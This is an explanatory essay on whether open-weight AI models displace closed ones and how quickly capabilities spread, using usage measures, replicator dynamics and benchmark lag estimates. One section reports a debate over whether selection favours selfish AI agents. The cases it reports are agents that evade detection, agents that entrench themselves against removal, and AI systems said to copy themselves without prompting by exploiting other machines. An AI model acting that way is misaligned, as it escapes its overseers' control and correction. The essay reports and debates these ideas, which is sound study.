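# Do better open-weight AI models displace closed ones, and how fast do AI capabilities spread?

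## Open and closed models, and what displacement would mean

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A closed model's parameters stay with its developer, or with cloud companies under contract with it, and customers use the model over the internet. Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 are open-weight, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are closed. Some companies release both kinds. OpenAI sells closed models and published the weights of two others in August 2025.

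Open-weight models usually cost much less to use, and nobody needs permission to copy them. Many people in the industry therefore expect a good one to spread quickly and take users from closed models. Testing that expectation requires defining some terms, because the answer depends on what one counts.

### How developers make and run language models

Most of the models discussed here are large language models, which developers train on very large collections of text to produce text and code. Each model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which govern how strongly the units of a neural network act on one another. Training means adjusting these numbers until the outputs are good. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The finished model is a set of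 files, which cost almost nothing to copy.

Running a finished model to get an output is called inference. The model takes in and produces text in tokens, which are often a short word or part of a longer one, and companies charge by the token. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) gives the November 2025 price of OpenAI's GPT-5 as $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Output costs more because the model generates it step by step but takes in the prompt in a single pass, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). Models that work through a problem before answering also produce "reasoning" tokens, which the customer pays for too.

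Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller body of data, for example to make it better at legal drafting or at a language with few speakers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers. With or without LoRA, the result is a derivative of the original model. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate the outputs of another, usually stronger one. This requires only the outputs, so a developer can distill a closed model even though its weights are private.

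People often write "open source" when "open-weight" would be more accurate. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, and some attach licences that limit use. For these reasons, Bengio and colleagues do not count Llama as open source. They set out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to models that come with data, code and no restrictions. The important distinction for displacement is whether outsiders can download the weights. Once they have done so, the developer cannot take back their copies or make them install a correction. Hugging Face, the main site for publishing models, can delete only the copy it hosts.

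### From developer to user

Several kinds of company help bring a model to its users. The developer trains the model. A host runs it on its own hardware and sells inference. A gateway passes customers' requests to many models and hosts through one interface, typically for a fee. OpenRouter, the leading gateway, charges 5.5% when customers buy credit. An application company turns the model into a product, such as a coding tool or a customer-service assistant. One company can play several of these roles. OpenAI trains its GPT models, sells inference on them and runs ChatGPT, so a ChatGPT subscriber deals only with OpenAI.

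The developer of a closed model decides who may host it. Anthropic offers Claude on its own platform and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A company without such an agreement doesn't have the weights, so it cannot offer the same model for less. The developer of an open-weight model largely gives up that control by publishing the weights. Together AI, Cerebras, Groq and other hosts run the same weights and compete on price, speed and reliability. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 inference providers in early 2025 and 90 late that year. Most of the newcomers served open models, and some models had more than 20 hosts. A user with enough hardware can also run the model at home or in the office, without a host or gateway.

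Nobody has a good count of that local use. Gateways record only the traffic that passes through them, and closed developers keep their totals private. Nagle and Yue estimate that the OpenRouter data they used cover just under 1% of the market for language-model inference. The data also leave out chatbot subscriptions and fine-tuned models. Public data therefore miss most direct use of closed models as well as private use of open ones, and it is hard to know which omission is larger.

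### The argument for displacement

Written out, the expectation that open-weight models will win has five steps:

1. Anyone can copy the weights of a published model freely.
2. Users pick the better model.
3. Better open-weight models therefore spread fast and displace closed ones.
4. Capability therefore diffuses quickly from the leading developers to everyone else.
5. Fast diffusion changes AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability or effect) and the options for governing AI.

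The best-known version comes from inside Google, where a senior engineer circulated a document among his colleagues in early April 2023. *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) published the leaked text on 4 May, and *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023) identified the writer as Luke Sernau. A moat, in the investor Warren Buffett's usage, is a lasting advantage that protects a profitable business from competitors. Sernau thought that neither Google nor OpenAI had one.

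Meta introduced its LLaMA model on 24 February 2023 without making the weights public, but they leaked within about a week. Sernau wrote his memo shortly afterwards, and it includes a timeline of what followed. On 13 March Stanford released Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA, and a programmer showed how to do that kind of fine-tuning within hours on a single consumer graphics card. By 18 March LLaMA was running at a usable speed on a MacBook. On 19 March a group from several universities released Vicuna, which they had trained for $300 on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

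Sernau concluded that people would stop paying for restricted models once free ones were about as good. He expected small models, which many people could improve cheaply and often, to overtake giant ones, and he wanted Google to publish the weights of some of its small models. He cited image generation as a precedent, because he thought the open model Stable Diffusion had made OpenAI's Dall-E increasingly irrelevant. He also concluded that tight control over a closed model achieves little, because anyone with a forbidden purpose can use a free model instead.

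The evidence was thin even then. Vicuna's supposed parity with Google's chatbot Bard rested on a comparison judged by GPT-4, a method that Sernau himself called suspect. Human judges compared Berkeley's Koala, another small model, with ChatGPT. In more than half of cases they preferred Koala or had no preference, but they chose ChatGPT slightly more often than Koala. LLaMA's licence also ruled out commercial use, so a business could not lawfully have moved its work to the derivatives that impressed Sernau. Patel and Ahmad published the memo with a note that they disagreed with it.

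The memo's view became widespread anyway. Nagle and Yue treat it as the industry's "prevailing mental model", in which price and performance largely determine which model people choose and other influences fade. But they found that users stayed with closed models even when an open one was cheaper and scored higher on benchmarks, the standard tests of ability.

Some weaknesses in this argument are clear even without data. Weights can be copied for free, but running them costs money and the largest models need specialised computing systems, so open weights mainly give most users a choice of hosts rather than a model they run themselves. "Better" is also vague, since a model can be strong at translation but poor at programming, or accurate but slow. And use of a new model can grow very fast without displacing any other model, if people use it for work that no model did before.

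### What to count

Displacement, strictly, means that users move existing work from one model to another. The figures that people cite for it mostly measure something else:

- Downloads count copies fetched from a site such as Hugging Face. One copy may serve a million users or none, and automated systems often fetch the same files repeatedly. Closed models have no downloads to compare.
- Derivatives count the models that others have built from a published one. Sernau put the cost of a LoRA derivative at about $100, so a long list of them may reflect a lot of cheap experiments.
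- Tokens count the text that a model processes. The measure favours wordy models and long jobs. In Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), a report on traffic through that company's gateway, Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor K2.5.
- Requests count calls to a model, and a one-line translation weighs as much as a call with a whole code base attached.
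- Customers count the people or firms that use a model at all. A firm that is trying it out for an afternoon may look the same as one that depends on it.
- Spending counts money, or an estimate of it. Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, which leaves out any discounts.

Downloads and fine-tunes are good evidence of developer interest, but Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) rightly treats production use as a separate and harder question. Measures of use can also differ widely. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models accounted for 29% of tokens but under 4% of spending on Vercel's gateway in June 2026, and that about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran such a model in production.

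An invented example shows how such gaps arise. A gateway offers its 100 customers two models for a month. The closed model costs $5 per million tokens and uses 2,000 tokens per request. The open-weight model costs $0.50 per million tokens but reasons at greater length, using 6,000 tokens per request.

| Measure | Open-weight model | Closed model | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 6 billion | 4 billion | 60% |
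| Requests | 1 million | 2 million | 33% |
| Customers (20 use both) | 30 | 90 | 30% of all customers |
| Spending | $3,000 | $20,000 | 13% |

The open-weight model leads on tokens and trails on everything else, most of all on spending. None of the four rows shows whether it displaced anything, because the same table could result with or without displacement. Suppose the open-weight model arrived this month. If the closed model also handled 2 million requests last month, it has lost no work, although its token share has dropped from 100% to 40%. If it handled 3 million last month and one million of these have moved to the open-weight model, then a third of the work has moved and total spending has fallen from $30,000 to $23,000. In that case, the open-weight model's 60% token share is nearly twice the share of work that moved.

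Telling the two cases apart requires records of what the same customers did before and after. Vercel described the demand for Kimi K3 as "new rather than diverted" because older Kimi models had lost little volume. That makes it unlikely that the work moved from older Kimi models, but it could still have come from Claude or GPT.

The best measure depends on the purpose. Spending is most relevant to whether closed developers can pay for their next training run, but it understates how much work has moved to a cheaper model. If half of all tokens go to a model that costs a tenth as much as the others, that model receives only 9% of the spending. Tokens and customers are better measures of how far a capability has spread. A few downloads may be enough for misuse, since a capable group needs only one copy.

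### Two delays

A new capability usually appears in a closed model first. The capability lag is the time until an open-weight model matches that closed model on a stated measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts this lag at only several months, and Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year. The adoption lag is the time from a model's release until a stated share of potential users rely on it. The delay before a capability comes into wide use through open-weight models is the capability lag plus the adoption lag. If an open-weight model catches up after 8 months, and a third of the firms that could use it rely on it 14 months later, the delay is 22 months. Halving the capability lag would shorten that delay by only 4 months.

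Capabilities also spread through closed models, and a closed chatbot can reach a very large number of people before any open-weight model catches up with it. The sum therefore describes only spread through open-weight models, which matters most for people whom closed developers refuse, price out or do not serve. The adoption lag also varies greatly with the user. Someone who wants to misuse a model and has the hardware can start the day the weights are released, while a hospital that has to test the model, agree contracts and train its staff may need a year or more.

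## Natural selection as a description of how models spread

The adoption lag depends on how fast a new model gains on those already in use. Natural selection is a simple account of this kind of change, in which a type that reproduces faster than its rivals makes up a growing share of the population. The account fits AI models well in some ways and badly in others, and both the similarities and the differences help judge whether better open-weight models should displace closed ones.

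### The three conditions, applied to models

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants reproduce more than others. None of them requires genes or living things. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet all three. For open-weight models they look like this:

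- Variation comes from new releases and from fine-tuning, which turns one release into many versions.
- Inheritance is closest in fine-tuning, where the new model starts from its parent's weights. A model that developers train from scratch inherits too, because they reuse the architectures, data and training methods that worked before.
- Differential reproduction means that people copy, host and further train some models more than others.

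Copying, hosting and further training don't always go together, so a model may lead on downloads or derivatives and trail on paid use.

Lewontin's conditions also don't specify what counts as an individual. It could be a single model, so that each new Llama competes with the last one. It could also be a lineage, so that Llama and all its derivatives rise or fall together, or a technique such as LoRA, which spreads across lineages and companies. Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that the biologist Richard Dawkins treated genes as the unit of selection because organisms don't last long enough. Successors replace many models within months, which is a reason to look at lineages and techniques as well.

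If an open-weight developer publishes a cheaper way to run models and every closed developer adopts it, the technique has spread to the whole industry, but the open-weight developer's own model may not have gained any users. One therefore has to track models or lineages to find out whether open models displace closed ones, and also track techniques to find out how fast capabilities spread.

### The replicator equation

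The replicator equation describes how the shares of competing types change. Take two types, open and closed, and suppose that the use of each grows at a constant rate. Let p be the open type's share and s its growth rate minus the closed type's. Then

dp/dt = s·p(1−p)

The share grows slowly at first, when p is small, and slowly again near the end, when 1−p is small. It grows fastest at 50%, so a graph of the share over time is an S-curve. The solution is simplest in terms of the odds, p/(1−p). Their natural logarithm is the logit of p, and it rises in a straight line:

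logit p(t) = logit p(0) + s·t

Suppose an open-weight model starts with 2% of use and s is 0.35 a month. Its odds are 2 to 98, so its logit is −3.89. The logit is 0 at a 50% share, so the model needs 3.89/0.35 months, or about 11, to reach half of all use. Its share is 5.5% after three months, 14% after six and 32% after nine, and it passes 90% in the eighteenth month. If s were half as large, reaching 50% would take 22 months. With s at 0.35, starting from 1% instead of 2% would add only two months.

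The equation includes only the difference between the two growth rates, so the S-curve can arise with or without displacement, as can any other figure for share. If open use grows at a rate of 0.40 a month and closed use at 0.05, each has half the market after 11 months, and closed use has grown by about 74%. If open use instead grows at 0.30 and closed use shrinks at 0.05, each again has half the market after 11 months, but closed use has fallen by about 43%.

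The assumption that s is constant is also strong. Developers release new models every few months, and each release can change s or reverse its sign. The figure of 0.35 is invented. Real usage data, discussed in a later section, can at best show what s was over some past period.

### What makes a model fit

Biologists call a type fit if it reproduces well, and Hendrycks likewise uses the word for the degree to which an AI system propagates. The claim that the fittest model spreads is therefore true by definition. A useful prediction requires identifying the traits that make a model spread and measuring them beforehand.

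Capability and price are two such traits. The licence determines whether a business may use the model, and size determines whether it fits on hardware that the user already has. Ease of use covers many small things, such as good documentation, support in common software and a host that rarely goes down. A model can be more capable than its rivals and still lose to them once the effects of all its traits are added up. Suppose a model's lower price adds 0.30 a month to s, but the trouble of moving to it subtracts 0.25. Then s is 0.05, and going from 2% to 50% takes about six and a half years, which is longer than any model stays current.

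Some models on Hugging Face have succeeded without being very capable. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models there. The most downloaded was a classifier that detects explicit images, a narrow task that many websites need done. The image generator FLUX.1-dev had the most direct derivatives. Laufer and colleagues also found that the few models with a DOI, a permanent identifier like those given to academic papers, got 29 times as many downloads as the rest. They suggest that a DOI may make a model more visible and trustworthy, or that people may prefer models that are already popular and well documented.

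Fitness also depends on who is choosing, so selection leads to coexistence when users' needs differ enough. Suppose half the market cares most about price and gives the open type an s of 0.35, while the other half cares most about reliability and gives it an s of −0.35. The open type takes nearly all of the first half, disappears from the second and settles at about 50% overall. The total alone would look like an S-curve that stops halfway, although selection is nearly complete in both halves.

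### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer and colleagues also wanted to know whether models inherit traits as organisms do. Each model on Hugging Face has metadata, a block of structured text that lists its licence, languages, task and, if the uploader recorded it, its parent. The researchers used the parent links to build family trees. A child could be a fine-tune, an adapter (a small add-on of the kind that LoRA produces), a merge of several models or a quantization, which is a compressed copy that stores the weights less precisely. The tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 contains 147 models over five generations. IBM's original has 18 children, 13 quantizations and 5 fine-tunes. Only two of the 18 have children of their own.

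The researchers measured resemblance by treating each model's metadata as a stand-in for DNA. They converted the metadata into a list of weighted terms, in which rare terms count for more than common ones (a method called TF-IDF). They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same terms in the same proportions and 0 when they have no terms in common. This part of the study covered only fine-tunes. The researchers got the same general result with two other measures of similarity, and when they applied all three measures to the models' documentation pages, or model cards.

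Models in the same family resembled one another far more than random pairs did, as inheritance would predict. But siblings (fine-tunes of the same parent) resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random mutation would have the opposite effect. If each child changed 10% of its parent's traits at random, it would share 90% with the parent, but two siblings would share only about 81%. So people who fine-tune a model tend to make the same changes to it. Some of the similarity between siblings may also come from fine-tuning tools, which often write part of a model's description automatically.

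Laufer and colleagues then traced the direction of these changes. About 15% of 320,065 parent-child links involved a change of licence. These changes ran mostly one way, with 84% of them fitting a single ranking of the 20 most common licences. Derivatives tend to replace restrictive commercial licences, such as those of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, with permissive ones such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, or with "copyleft" licences, which require derivatives to stay open. Gemma's terms require anyone who shares a derivative to pass on the same agreement, so some of these changes may well breach the original licence.

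Languages and documentation drifted in similar ways. Base models often list many languages, whereas derivatives list one or a few, usually including English. The researchers found no comparable drift towards Chinese, although the number of Chinese models was growing. On average, a parent's model card is about twice as long as its child's, and around 30% of derivatives have cards labelled as automatically generated.

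Laufer and colleagues read these drifts as signs of pressure from the market or from developers' habits. That may be right, but a change between parent and child is a bias in mutation, not selection. Showing selection for permissive licences would require evidence that models with such licences have more descendants than otherwise similar models without them, which Laufer and colleagues did not test. Their data do show that reproduction is extremely unequal. The 191,072 fine-tuning links yield almost 120 million pairs of siblings, which is only possible if a few parents have huge numbers of children. It remains unclear why those particular parents have so many.

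The ten largest families grew along S-curves, but this is weak evidence for the replicator equation. The curves count the models in a family, while the equation describes shares, and a family would also trace an S-curve if people gradually lost interest in it. The family trees also include only links that uploaders recorded, show two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 as unrelated, and leave out closed models.

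### Hendrycks's argument and the replies to it

Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, goes beyond market share to draw a conclusion about future AI agents, which would pursue goals with little supervision. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If so, the most influential agents will probably be selfish. He calls an agent selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own kind at others' expense, whether or not it has any intentions.

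Ordinary business decisions can select for selfish AI agents even if nobody wants them. If one company instructs its agent never to break the law and another instructs its agent not to get caught, the second agent has more options, so over time it will tend to earn more, and competitors will copy it. Similarly, a company that cuts back will drop an agent that is easy to switch off and keep one so closely tied into its daily work that removing it would be disruptive. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between countries to put anyone who holds back at a disadvantage, and he expects AI generations to be so short that selection could act very quickly.

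He finds an early sign of this in the history of AI. IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect, while later deep-learning systems are more capable but much harder to understand. This is decent evidence that competition rewards performance over transparency, but it isn't evidence of selfishness, the most important part of his argument.

Boudry and Friederich, two philosophers, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are docile, because breeders bred the docile dogs and not the aggressive ones. Selection reliably produces selfishness only when nobody controls who reproduces. People still decide which AI systems to develop, release and copy, so Boudry and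 Friederich think AI development is more like domestication than evolution in the wild.

Boudry and Friederich answer the point about competition with the history of aviation. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators insisted on safety. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and its workings are obscure. They add that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since an army could breed them for lethality. They also agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems selfish and dangerous if the systems began to copy themselves and compete without human control, or "go feral".

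The comparison with domestication is harder to apply to open-weight models because nobody controls all the copies. *Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans choose what reproduces, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without such control. They object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control, whereas anyone can cheaply copy and alter open weights. They think this resembles ecology more than husbandry, since a developer may select for docility, but a social platform may then select for engagement and a criminal for skill at attack.

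In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes this objection and replies that having many breeders is not the same as having none. Medieval farmers produced crop varieties through many separate choices, with no central programme. When breeders want different things, it is also less likely that every lineage will converge on the same trait. Boudry concedes that some people will breed harmful models, but he attributes the harm to their aims rather than to evolution.

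In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that even careful breeders can only test how a system behaves, so they may miss rare and catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but worry that it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

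Boudry's description of how open-weight models spread among users is the more accurate so far. People choose which models to download, host and fine-tune, so their preferences largely determine which models multiply. But Müller and colleagues are right that no single authority sets those preferences. Some people prefer models without safeguards, and those models will spread too. If agents started to copy themselves in large numbers, their spread would no longer depend on what users want, and the market comparison would stop being useful.

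### A formal treatment

The writers on both sides of this dispute argue mostly from examples. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, instead proves theorems about what training and selection favour. The setting is a finite set of possible states of the world and a model that treats some of them as the same. The question is how well such a model can predict the next token. Its lowest possible loss, or average prediction error, has two parts:

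lowest loss = unavoidable uncertainty + cost of merging states

The unavoidable part would remain even if the model distinguished every state perfectly, because text is never fully predictable. The part due to merging measures how much the merged states differ in what they make likely to come next (a weighted Jensen-Shannon divergence). It is zero exactly when the model merges only states that are indistinguishable in its training text. Dalla Riva's experiments use languages as the states and translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto* as the texts. A model that treats two languages as one will predict badly wherever a passage would continue differently in each.

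Dalla Riva then considers a population of models. If models vary, pass on their traits and reproduce more when their loss is lower, selection pushes the population towards a lower cost of merging. The theorem does not show that the AI industry meets these conditions, and the experiments use very small models that Dalla Riva compares to laboratory organisms. Users also choose models for many reasons besides prediction error. The more practical result is that a model that is ideal for its training text can still do badly in use if users need distinctions that the text did not contain. Similarly, an open-weight model could top a benchmark and then disappoint the companies that try it.

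### Where the analogy strains

Developers change models on purpose, whereas mutations in nature arise regardless of what an organism needs. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in its summary of *Evolvable AI*, notes that AI systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design rather than by chance mutation. Boudry and Friederich add that engineers can make large changes at once, while evolution mostly takes small steps. In the replicator equation, s can therefore change sharply overnight. A closed developer that is losing customers can cut its price the same week, and an open one can drop a licence clause that put businesses off.

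Traits also pass sideways between lineages. Developers can merge the weights of two or more models, distill one model into another, or read a rival's paper. Laufer and colleagues found merges much rarer than other derivatives and left them out of their measurements of resemblance. But they expect that frequent merging could eventually connect nearly all models into one network. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" as lineages become tangled in this way, and they expect the most sideways transfer where companies publish their models.

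A lineage gains share only while it has an advantage, and sideways transfer gives its rivals the same advantage. If the model that started at 2% owes its whole lead to one technique, and closed developers adopt that technique after six months, s falls to zero and the model stays at 14%. It keeps its users, but closed models still handle most of the work, now using the same technique. Fast diffusion of techniques can therefore slow displacement, although people often speak of the two as if they went together.

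Selection does not favour open-weight models as such, because closed models also meet Lewontin's conditions. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI builds each new model with data, methods and staff experience from the last one, and it can test many variants before it releases any. Customers then use some releases more than others. Publishing the weights lets many more people produce variants, but most of these are small changes to a finished model, and only a few developers carry out the expensive step of training a new base model. A closed developer can also study an open-weight model in full and use whatever it finds, subject to the licence, while outsiders can learn from a closed model only through its outputs and what its developer publishes.

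## How far open models trail closed ones, and how they catch up

Selection can favor a better open-weight model over its closed rivals only if such a model exists. On most independent tests in 2026, no open-weight model beat the frontier, meaning the most capable models available at the time. The best open-weight models were about as capable as closed models released three to ten months earlier, and some of the cheaper closed models available at the time were close rivals.

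### Better than which closed models?

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, is a good example of how much depends on the comparison. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it on nine benchmarks in five fields, from mathematics to cybersecurity. CAISI (2026) combined the results using item response theory, a method that originated in psychological testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and looks for the values that best fit the record of successes and failures under the formula

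chance of success = 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ))

CAISI reports ability on a scale where 200 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by about three.

| Model | Kind | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed, frontier | 1260 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed, from February 2026 | 999 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 800 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Closed, cheaper tier | 749 |

GPT-5.5's 460-point lead means its odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as good as DeepSeek V4 Pro's. Among past frontier models, V4 Pro was most similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini were close enough that their margins of error overlap. CAISI compared those two models' costs on seven benchmarks. V4 Pro cost less on five of them, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

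A company that relies on GPT-5.5 for hard programming would give up a lot by moving to V4 Pro. A company still using GPT-5 to sort customer emails would give up little, since that job doesn't get harder when better models come out. But it could also move to GPT-5.4 mini, which is closed. The claim that open models are better is therefore most plausible when they are compared with ageing closed models, and much less plausible when they are compared with those that closed developers now promote.

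### How to measure a lag

The capability lag depends on which closed model one counts from. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, just above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). K2.6 came out more than eight months after GPT-5, which is how long people without access to GPT-5 waited for an equivalent. But Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to score higher than K2.6, so closed models had been ahead of K2.6's level for only five months.

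Epoch uses the shorter count and calculates it for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It does this daily because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out, so it is shortest on release days. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch recalculates them on many random resamples of the benchmark results and counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it wins in at least 5% of them. This rule is lenient, because a model can pass it and still probably be worse. The average lag was four months, or six if Epoch required the open-weight model's central score to be higher. Epoch had earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

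*How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the coding benchmark WeirdML, divides each benchmark into score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, it measures the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open-weight model to do so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 on 20 January 2025, so the gap is 4.3 months for any threshold first reached by o1-preview among closed models and by R1 among open-weight ones. The analysis draws on about 110 such gaps from 17 benchmarks. Few benchmarks cover every important model, so Claude Opus 4.7 judged which gaps to trust, and the analysts overruled it in some cases.

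This method dates each gap to the release of the open-weight model that closed it. It leaves out capability levels that no open-weight model has reached yet, so it can't show how long today's best closed models will stay ahead, which nobody can measure until an open-weight model matches them.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measures the lag in cybersecurity alone, for two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as reverse-engineering a program, and had both models attack simulated computer networks. It then looked for earlier closed models with similar results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares GLM-5.2 with closed models on CAISI's own set of benchmarks.

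yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, took a release-day reading from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular composite of benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on it, level with GPT-5.4, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The most recent readings come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. One is from September 2026 and concerns a test of visual reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture. The other, from 16 October 2026, applies a cybersecurity version of the ECI to GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

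| Source | Measure | Open-weight models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | ECI | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | ECI | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| *How far behind are open models* | 9 public benchmarks | Best available in 2026 | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | 8 private benchmarks | Best available in 2026 | 8–10 |
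| CAISI | Five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI | Overall capability | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 |
| AISI | Long simulated cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | Open-weight models generally | 7 |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

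AISI warns against applying its figures beyond cyber skills. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones rather than open models with closed ones, though the leading Chinese models in its tests were open-weight.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread comes from whether developers could see the test beforehand. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and some were not public. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

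CAISI found the same pattern with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8. Faulty installation probably doesn't explain the gap, because CAISI ran both models itself and reproduced their developers' published scores on GPQA-Diamond.

Epoch suspects open-weight developers tune their models to public benchmarks more aggressively than closed developers. A developer can do this without cheating, by training on many tasks of the same type as the test, or it can fail to remove the test questions from its training data. Either way, the score rises more than the general ability the test is supposed to measure. The WeirdML analysts think some of this inflation probably affects private tests too, and they speculate that the gap between open and closed models in real work is larger than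 any benchmark shows.

Saturation also hides differences, because once most models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, a better model can score only slightly higher. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99% and GPT-5.5 between 96% and 100%. Averaging those three tests with PortBench gives a gap of about 10 percentage points between the two models, although the gap on PortBench alone is 36 points.

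That is a reason to be cautious about figures from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. According to Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, Mozilla put the average lead of closed models at 8.04 percentage points in January 2024, 0.5 in August 2024 and close to zero in February 2025, after the release of R1. The lead then grew to 3.3 points as closed reasoning models pulled ahead. Mozilla concluded that open models are "no longer playing catch-up", which is hard to reconcile with that growth.

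A gap in percentage points also doesn't translate into months of lag. A model that scores 95% fails about three times as often as one that scores 98.3%, while models that score 50% and 53.3% fail almost equally often. Both gaps are 3.3 percentage points, but on CAISI's scale the first would be roughly 200 points and the second less than 25.

Long tasks give weaker models more chances to fail. One of AISI's simulations is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with the older Opus 4.5. Small differences in reliability could produce this pattern. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes all 32 steps about 72% of the time, but at 97% per step that falls to 38%. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a particular cyber skill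 or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. It had fewer simulations than short tasks and treats the simulations as weaker evidence.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on a composite of tests they selected for AI agents. Cloutier and colleagues, who work at the research firm SemiAnalysis, still prefer Fable for their daily work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places K3 significantly below the newest closed models at cyber tasks.

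Estimates of the lag can also miss closed models that the public can't use. Epoch can only score models with enough public results, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best ones. In CAISI's tests of developing software exploits, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not generally available, earned 57% of the possible points. Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy, earned 38%, and GLM-5.2 earned 21%. Models that are released may already be months old. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. A lag based on release dates is the right measure for customers, but it understates how far ahead closed developers are internally.

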